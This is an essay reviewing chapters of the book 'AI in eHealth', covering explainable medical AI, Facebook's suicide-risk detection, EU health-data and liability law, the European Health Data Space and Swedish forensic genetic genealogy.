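In July 2021 Boris Babic and colleagues warned in the journal *Science* against explanations that a second program produces after an opaque medical AI model has reached its result. LIME, one of the methods in chapter 6, works this way. One of Babic's co-authors, I. Glenn Cohen, also endorsed "AI in eHealth". The Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin* (2021) summarises the *Science* article and collects replies from five German and Austrian researchers.

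Ute Schmid, a computer scientist in Bamberg, finds the argument plausible. The reasons such a program gives can differ from the real ones, and a convincing explanation can lead doctors to approve results without questioning them. A patient could even be worse off than with no explanation, because she might contest a reason that played no part in the decision. Babic and colleagues recommend using models that people can understand directly, where possible.

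The respondents defend explanation on different grounds. Andreas Holzinger, who works on medical AI in Graz, argues that lawyers must be able to trace an error after harm occurs. The theologian Peter Dabrock accuses the article of attacking a straw man and insists that a human must be able to justify the decision, whatever the algorithm did. The medical ethicist Robert Ranisch thinks patients would probably choose a more reliable diagnosis over a more explainable one, since they may not be able to follow a doctor's reasoning either. But he considers some transparency necessary for talking to patients, and suggests that a program indicate how certain it is in each case.

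Schmid also suggests showing the doctor a similar case that the program would classify differently. This resembles the Court's idea of telling people how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation avoids much of the problem that the *Science* article describes, because anyone with access to the model can check it by changing a value and running the model again. But it describes the model rather than the patient's body, so if the program would have rated her risk lower with a different blood value, a drug that changes this value will not necessarily make her healthier.

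The warning justifies testing explanations before doctors rely on them and requiring evidence that the software works. People still need reasons for its judgments, because a program that is right in 95% of cases can be wrong about the person asking.

### Suicide detection on Facebook

In chapter 3, Celedonia and colleagues discuss software that assesses people who never asked for medical advice. Facebook scans posts for signs of suicide risk. According to Kennedy and Ramirez, in *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, the company trained the algorithm on posts that users had reported. Its inputs include the words, the time of posting and other people's reactions. Facebook may then show the user a helpline. If the danger seems imminent, its staff can use the person's location data to ask emergency services to visit. There were about 3,500 of these "wellness checks" in 2018.

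Even an accurate system would produce many false alarms because few users are in immediate danger. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of a million users are in immediate danger, and that a system finds 90 of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. That is about 1,000 people wrongly flagged, so around 92% of the system's alarms would be false. Human reviewers can remove some of these errors, but they have only a few posts to judge from.

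*Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2021), an open companion paper to the chapter, describes a person whom the police took to a psychiatric hospital, who had no history of mental illness and denied having suicidal thoughts. Where mental illness carries a stigma, relatives who learn of an alarm may break off contact, and this isolation can increase the risk of suicide. Police visits can turn violent, particularly in communities that have reason to distrust the police. Kennedy and Ramirez add that a check could lead to prosecution in countries where attempted suicide is a crime.

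Missed cases are just as serious. In 2020 a man died during a Facebook livestream even though a friend had repeatedly reported the stream to moderators. The case for detection is therefore strong, and Celedonia and colleagues call Facebook's algorithm an appropriate response to a serious problem, but they object to the lack of safeguards.

### The privacy gap and the information fiduciary

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, protects records held by hospitals, insurers and similar organisations. A hospital that predicts suicide from patient records has to follow it, but Facebook generally does not have to when it makes the same prediction from users' posts. Celedonia and colleagues compare Facebook's algorithm to a large medical research project and want similar rules for it. A panel of independent experts would review it before Facebook collected any sensitive data, and users would have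 to give informed consent.

The expert review in this proposal is better than the consent part. Experts could ask for error rates in each language and group, which Celedonia and colleagues say are not really known. Consent is harder because people at high risk may be the least likely to switch on such a system, and those who agreed years ago may have forgotten about it.

The paper also adopts the legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea of an "information fiduciary", a company that owes its users special duties because it holds their data. Celedonia and colleagues apply three duties to suicide detection:

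- The duty of care requires competence and diligence. Facebook might have to prove that an independent body had tested its algorithm for safety and effectiveness.
- The duty of loyalty requires the company to act in users' interests and avoid conflicts with its own.
- The duty of confidentiality forbids it to disclose sensitive information without consent.

Confidentiality would help less than it seems to. As the paper acknowledges, doctors may break it when patients are a danger to themselves, and Facebook's alarms are about that same danger. The duty of care would help more, because it covers whether the alarm is reliable and whether a police visit is a sensible response.

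Loyalty requires someone to decide what is in people's best interest, a problem that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned in 2019. Kennedy and Ramirez argue that a single algorithm cannot decide this for users around the world, because some people's wish to die is rational and cultures disagree about suicide. This is a stronger objection to forced visits than to a helpline, which people can ignore. The objection also gives too little weight to how often a crisis passes. Celedonia and colleagues cite research in which Danish suicide prevention clinics offering counselling and practical support were linked to 29% fewer deaths. They want any algorithm to be connected to human help of this kind.

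They incorrectly write in their paper that the EU has banned Facebook's tool, citing a British newspaper article of 29 November 2017. The GDPR did not apply until May 2018, so no authority could have used it to ban the tool by then. Facebook had announced that week that it would eventually offer the tool worldwide except in the EU, which it most likely excluded because of the coming rules on sensitive data.

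AI chatbot providers face a similar choice between offering help and calling the police. In August 2025 OpenAI stated that ChatGPT directed suicidal users to crisis services and that the company did not report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. In September it announced that it would make an exception for teenagers by trying to alert their parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol must include referral to a crisis service but need not include calling the police.

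### Who is accountable, and under which law

Three more chapters discuss responsibility for medical AI. According to the summaries by Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, Eva Thelisson argues in chapter 7 that people will trust digital health only if policymakers address data breaches, discrimination and eugenics. She proposes a system of governance based on people's rights.

In chapter 10, Audrey Lebret calls for human rights impact assessments of medical AI. These would identify in advance whose rights a system might harm, and vulnerable groups would take part. She relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights because they also apply to companies that develop algorithms, but the Principles are not binding. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, made a similar assessment compulsory, but mainly for public bodies and providers of public services that use the high-risk systems listed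 in its Annex III. It did not place this duty on the developers Lebret wants to reach.

Jan Lüttringhaus asks in chapter 11 whether a company can settle in the country with the most convenient rules and treat patients elsewhere. The answer affects licences, data protection, contracts and compensation. EU law limits this strategy. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A company that targets consumers in a member state generally cannot use a choice-of-law clause to remove that state's mandatory protections. Non-contractual injury claims usually fall under the law of the country where the damage occurs. Enforcing a judgment against a company on another continent may still be difficult.

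Compensation will become easier to claim under the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states have to adopt by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that come onto the market after that date. It expressly includes software and AI systems, whether on a device or in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Injured people have to prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. The manufacturer can also be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply a necessary security update.

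The directive also partly fills the gaps in the right to explanation. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the software was defective or that the defect caused the damage, provided the patient shows that this is likely. These rules apply even when a doctor made the final decision, but they help only patients who have suffered damage and are prepared to sue.

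## Reuse of health data and the knowledge it produces

Much of the data behind medical software comes from ordinary care. A woman has a blood test because she feels tired, and ten years later a university uses the result to train a program, or a ministry uses it to plan hospital budgets. Lawyers call this secondary use. Chapters 8, 9 and 15 of "AI in eHealth" are about secondary use for research. Chapter 14 is about a murder investigation that relied on DNA data people had uploaded to trace their ancestors, and chapter 13 is about what to tell people when an analysis predicts an illness.

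*Three controversies in health data science* (Peek and Rodrigues, 2018) discusses an old rule in medical informatics, van der Lei's first law, that data should be used only for the purpose for which they were collected. One reason for the rule is that data may be unreliable for secondary use. For example, if doctors order a test only for patients who seem ill, researchers can learn little about healthy people from the results. The GDPR contains a similar principle to protect privacy, but it treats research as compatible with the original purpose if researchers apply safeguards.

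Consent and anonymisation, the traditional protections, work less well when health data are reused. Patients cannot give specific consent to a study that nobody has designed yet, and asking millions of patients again would be slow and expensive. Removing names does not always make a record anonymous, because a rare diagnosis combined with a date of birth and a postcode can still identify one person. Researchers who follow patients over time also need to link their records, so they often use pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name. These remain personal data, at least for anyone who can obtain the key that links codes to names.

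### Transparency and the research exemptions

Chapter 8, *The Principle of Transparency in Medical Research* (Forgó and Wagner, 2022), examines whether researchers can analyse large collections of electronic health records and still be open with patients. Its example is InteropEHRate, an EU-funded project to make health records compatible and available to research organisations. According to the chapter's summary, transparency is a fundamental feature of EU law, and machine learning makes it more necessary and harder to achieve.

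The GDPR itself loosens the duty for research. Article 89 lets the EU or a member state limit several of the patient's rights, and other articles contain further exceptions:

| Patient's right | Effect of the research rules |
|---|---|
| To see the data, correct them, restrict their use or object to it | EU or national law may limit it if the right would prevent or seriously impair the research |
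| To have the data erased | The GDPR itself makes an exception under the same condition |
| To receive information when the patient supplies the data directly | Remains |
| To receive information when the data come from someone else, such as a hospital | The researcher need not inform each person if this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

The last row matters most for machine learning. A university that receives two million records from hospitals will probably not write to every patient. It can instead publish a notice on its website, which few patients will see, and patients who do not know about a study cannot object to it. A Belgian research project, *Transparency in processing health data for public and private funded scientific research*, starts from the rule that the duty to inform applies whether researchers rely on consent, the public interest or their own legitimate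 interest. The exception for disproportionate effort can allow researchers to comply with this rule while most patients remain uninformed.

Machine learning adds a second difficulty, because researchers often search for patterns without knowing which ones they will find. They can still say who uses the data, for what kind of question and with what safeguards. They may be unable to say how the finished model weighs a blood value, which matters more if a hospital later uses the model to make decisions about patients, where the right to explanation may apply. Forgó and Wagner also discuss two non-EU texts, the Council of Europe's revised data protection convention and a recommendation on health data that the UN's privacy rapporteur presented in October 2019.

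### What counts as research

How narrow the exemptions are depends on how research is defined, and the GDPR has no binding definition. Under a recital, the term should be interpreted broadly and include privately funded work. For *The Interaction Between the GDPR Research Exemption and the Development of AI*, a presentation that preceded chapter 9, Meszaros and Corrales Compagnucci (2019) asked every data protection authority in the EU how it understood the exemption. None had a clear interpretation. The presentation also raised the concern that companies might choose the most permissive country.

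"AI in eHealth" illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case. A government gives Google health data for research on a medical app. Google delivers the app, then uses the results and the pseudonymised data to develop a smart watch. Because Google already knows a lot about the same people, it can identify them and offer them new services. Identifying people to offer them services is hard to defend as research, since advertising needs its own legal ground. The use of the data to develop the watch is less clear, because that can also be applied research.

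Meszaros and Corrales Compagnucci propose an EU-wide definition of scientific research and a ban on products that harm the rights of the people whose data went into them. A definition would not necessarily restrain companies. The United Kingdom has since adopted one that covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether commercial or not, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Google's watch could well qualify under such a definition. The ban would restrain companies more, but someone would have to decide which effects count as harm. Uncertainty also harms careful researchers, and Li names chilling effects among its consequences in *Removing Unnecessary Legal Hurdles in Copyright and Data Privacy for AI-Driven Research*.

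### Research that almost anyone can run

In chapter 9, *The Next Challenge for Data Protection Law*, Meszaros (2022) expects AI to change who does research. Personal computers gave individuals a machine that only institutions had owned before, and automated research might likewise let individuals do science that only institutions could do. He also argues that automated research extends the "black box" from a single result to the whole process, because neural networks cannot explain their reasoning as a researcher can, which leaves an ethics committee with little to examine.

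In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had mostly received a single prompt per problem. Open-ended work is harder. Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

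Health research, unlike mathematics, requires access to patient data, and better software does not remove that barrier. This suggests that hospitals and other holders of records are the best place for review. Ethics committees usually belong to universities or hospitals, so a person working alone at home may not have one. She still has to get the records from someone, who can require a research plan, limit what she takes away and log what her software does. This kind of review does not depend on understanding how the AI works. It fails when the data are already public or when people share them freely, as they do on genealogy websites.

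### Canada and the social licence

In *Health Research, eHealth, and Learning Healthcare Systems*, Harmon (2022) considers the same problem for an entire health system. A learning healthcare system continually analyses its own records and uses the results to improve care, which makes treatment and research harder to distinguish. Chapter 15 reviews the federal and provincial laws that govern health data in Canada, particularly in Nova Scotia.

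The chapter's summary mentions four shortcomings without listing them, and attributes them largely to two causes. One is the belief that private and public interests compete, so that any gain for research must reduce privacy. The other is that the older protections of consent and anonymisation don't suit modern uses of data. Canada's trade in medical records illustrates the second cause. Commercial data brokers there have collected about 1.2 million de-identified primary care records. The brokers did not need the patients' consent, even though the records contained detailed medical histories, because Canadian privacy laws have generally not covered de-identified data.

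Canada also makes poor use of the data it has. The Council of Canadian Academies (2023) found that the technical infrastructure was well established but the networks for sharing data were too scattered to form a national system.

Harmon wants the designers of such systems to consider their "social licence", meaning public acceptance beyond legal permission. England's care.data programme, the subject of an article in his bibliography, had a legal basis but lacked this acceptance. The health service planned to copy family doctors' records into a central database, but patients and doctors objected, and the government closed the programme in 2016.

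Public acceptance is difficult to turn into rules. In an exercise by HDRN Canada, a health data research network, 20 public and patient advisers agreed that three uses were acceptable: care for the individual patient, improvement of the health system by governments and administrators, and research at universities. They then proposed 85 requirements as essential but did not agree on which ones were, and some advisers opposed requirements that others insisted on. All of them had experience in health or with health data, so the wider public might agree even less. A social licence is therefore useful as a warning to governments that legality is not enough, but it cannot replace a law that specifies who gets the data.

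### The European Health Data Space

The EU adopted such a law after the book appeared. Regulation (EU) 2025/327 creates the European Health Data Space and obliges hospitals and many other holders of health data to make them available for secondary use. Its main rules are:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may obtain data? | Any person or organisation, public or private, with a permit from a national health data access body |
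| For what purposes? | Health research, including product development and the training of AI, as well as teaching and better care; public bodies may also use data for public health, policy and official statistics |
| What is forbidden? | Advertising, decisions that harm people, worse terms for jobs, insurance or loans, and the development of harmful products |
| How can patients refuse? | They can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds |
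| From when? | 26 March 2029 for most data, and 26 March 2031 for some categories, including genetic and clinical trial data |

Users work with the data in a secure environment and can take out only anonymous results. Automated research requires this kind of control at the source.

The regulation addresses the problem Meszaros and Corrales Compagnucci raise better than a definition of research would. In their example, Google could get a permit to train a medical program but could not use the data to advertise watches to patients. Whether it could use the data to develop the watch would depend on what the watch does for health.

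The result is more mixed for Harmon's concern. The opt-out avoids millions of individual consent requests, but it protects only people who know about it. It also does not stop projects that already have a permit, and member states may override it for certain important public purposes. Patients are included unless they opt out, so a social licence depends mainly on public information. Forgó and Wagner's worry about transparency therefore remains, since most people will learn about the system from general notices rather than a letter about a particular study.

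Criminal investigation is not among the permitted purposes. The Swedish police had already found DNA data elsewhere.

### A double murder in Linköping

On the morning of 19 October 2004, a man in the Swedish city of Linköping fatally stabbed an eight-year-old boy who was on his way to school, and then a 56-year-old woman who had witnessed the attack. He left behind a knife, a knitted cap and his DNA. Tillmar, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021) describe in *Getting the conclusive lead with investigative genetic genealogy* how the police conducted more than 9,000 interrogations and tested the DNA of more than 6,000 men without finding him. In chapter 14, *Data Protection Implications of Forensic Genealogy*, Dervanović (2022) examines the method that eventually identified him and its legal basis.

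The ordinary police profile covers 15 places in the genome. It can match a person or sometimes a parent, child or sibling, but not a distant cousin. Genealogy needs hundreds of thousands of small variations. Fagerholm, Tillmar and colleagues (2021), in *Forensic DNA traces and genealogy*, a report by the Swedish police, explain the process:

1. A laboratory analyses the trace and prepares a file that a genealogy database can read.
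2. The database compares the file with those of its users and lists people who share long stretches of DNA, with an estimate of how closely they are related.
3. A genealogist uses parish registers and other records to trace these relatives back to common ancestors.
4. The genealogist then follows the ancestors' descendants forward to the present and looks for the point where separate families meet. Sex, age and place narrow the list.
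5. The police take a sample from the remaining candidate and compare it with the trace in the ordinary way.

First cousins share about 12.5% of their DNA and third cousins about 0.8%, but even 0.8% can be enough for a lead. Suppose one of a suspect's matches descends from a couple who married in 1860, and another from an unrelated couple of the same period. If a single later marriage joined the two families, the suspect is probably a descendant of that marriage. This method can work even if he has never taken a DNA test. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), Erlich and colleagues estimated that a database of 1.28 million people would contain a third cousin or closer relative for about 60% of people of European descent.

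In June 2020 the police arrested a man whose profile matched the trace. Fagerholm and colleagues had also planned to test the method on a rape from 1995, but a search for close relatives in the police's own database solved that case first. That is a good reason to try this less intrusive search before genealogy, which can require examining hundreds or thousands of uninvolved people.

### Did the users make their data public?

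The police worked under the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement, not the GDPR. Both laws restrict the use of genetic data but make an exception for data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". Dervanović explores whether the police could rely on this exception. Her chapter's summary does not give her conclusion.

The exception has some merit. Users of GEDmatch, an American website, upload their DNA data so that strangers can find them. Since May 2019 the site has let users choose whether the police may search their data, and it excluded existing EU users unless they opted in. The number of searchable profiles fell sharply from about 1.3 million and had recovered to only about 325,000 by 2021.

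But agreeing to a search is different from publishing one's DNA. According to Fagerholm and colleagues, the list of matches contains names or aliases, email addresses and estimated relationships, but no DNA data. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR's version of the exception strictly, requiring people to have intended, by a clear action, to make the data accessible to the general public. A GEDmatch user who wants to find cousins probably does not meet this test.

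Even if she did, the exception would cover only her own data. The police also uploaded the suspect's DNA, which he had not made public, and drew conclusions about relatives who had never heard of the website. A specific law that limits such searches is therefore a better basis than the exception.

A company's terms are also an unreliable safeguard. GEDmatch once allowed police to search its database in a violent assault case in Utah, although its terms permitted searches only for murder and sexual assault. In July 2020, a security breach made the data in every account searchable for almost three hours, including the accounts of people who had refused police searches.

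### What Swedish law now allows

Police lawyers considered the pilot lawful in 2019 and saw no need to consult the data protection authority beforehand. According to the timeline in *DNA genealogy will become a police method in Sweden from 2025*, in 2021 the authority rejected the police's proposal for wider use because the method lacked a legal basis.

Since 1 July 2025, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2018:1693) om polisens behandling av personuppgifter* (2025) has allowed Sweden's national forensic centre to use a genealogy database after a prosecutor's decision. The case must be a murder, an aggravated rape or an aggravated rape of a child. There must be particular reason to believe that the DNA comes from the perpetrator, the search must be exceptionally important, and it must be obvious that less intrusive measures would fail. The database company may use the police's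 data only for the comparison and must delete them on request. The search may include only people who have agreed to the use of their data for criminal investigations.

The law avoids the question of whether the data are public by requiring this agreement, but it does not define agreement. By 2021 GEDmatch had made "opt-in" the default for new users. Under the GDPR a preselected choice is not valid consent, so the Swedish police should not treat these users as having agreed unless they confirmed the setting. A user's consent also cannot cover relatives, who must rely on the short list of crimes and the prosecutor's decision for protection.

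In the motion *Med anledning av prop. 2024/25:37 Biometri i brottsbekämpningen*, Jomshof asked for easier searches on behalf of the Sweden Democrats, but the Riksdag's justice committee recommended rejecting this and the other motions on the bill. The method has had a limited role in Swedish criminal cases so far, mainly because of the strict conditions, which reserve it for cases like Linköping.

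### When a correct prediction is the problem

Data protection law mostly deals with misuse and error. *Regulating the 'Benefits' of eHealth* (Stauch, 2022, chapter 13) examines analysis that works as intended and gives the correct result. For example, a hospital might run a new program on old scans and find that a man who once came in with a broken wrist has a 30% risk of serious heart disease within ten years. Someone then has to decide whether to tell him. According to the chapter's summary, that decision will increasingly fall to organisations outside traditional health care, such as app companies.

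The case for telling someone about a predicted disease is strong if the prediction is reliable, the disease is serious and early treatment helps. It is weaker if nothing can be done. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine entitles people to know what others have learned about their health, but also requires doctors to respect a wish not to know. Roberto Andorno, whose work appears in Stauch's bibliography, bases the right not to know on autonomy.

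This right has a practical flaw, because asking the man whether he wants the result already tells him that there is one. Hospitals can reduce the problem by asking all patients in advance and separating treatable from untreatable illnesses. But a general answer given years earlier may not fit a risk that nobody could predict at the time.

Stauch asks how well liability rules deal with failures to warn and unwanted disclosure, but the summary does not answer the question. English law offers only limited help to people who were not warned. In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020), doctors knew that a man had Huntington's disease, an incurable hereditary illness, and that his pregnant daughter therefore had a 50% risk of having inherited it. He refused to let them tell her. The High Court held that the trust had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his confidentiality, but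 found that it had not breached this duty.

Proving causation is another obstacle, and predictions make it harder. A patient in England must generally prove that a warning would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If early treatment succeeds in 40% of cases, she usually receives no compensation, no matter how careless the failure to warn her was.

Unwanted disclosure is no easier to litigate. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case in which a doctor, with his patient's permission, had told the patient's ex-wife that the patient had Huntington's disease and that their two children might have inherited it. She became depressed and sued. The court refused damages because it regarded such news as a general risk of life. It did not have to decide what a doctor owes someone who receives unwanted news about their own genes.

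A doctor has a professional duty of care, but an app company's duty to volunteer a prediction would depend mainly on its contract and on what it promised users. Under the GDPR, people can ask for the data a company holds about them, which generally include its predictions, but they have to know to ask.

The European Health Data Space regulation addresses this more directly for research. A data user who makes a significant finding about someone's health must report it to the access body, which informs the hospital or other holder of the data. The holder then tells the patient or the treating doctor under the conditions of national law, and patients can ask not to be told. This gives the task to someone who can find the patient, but the regulation does not specify how high a risk must be to count as significant.
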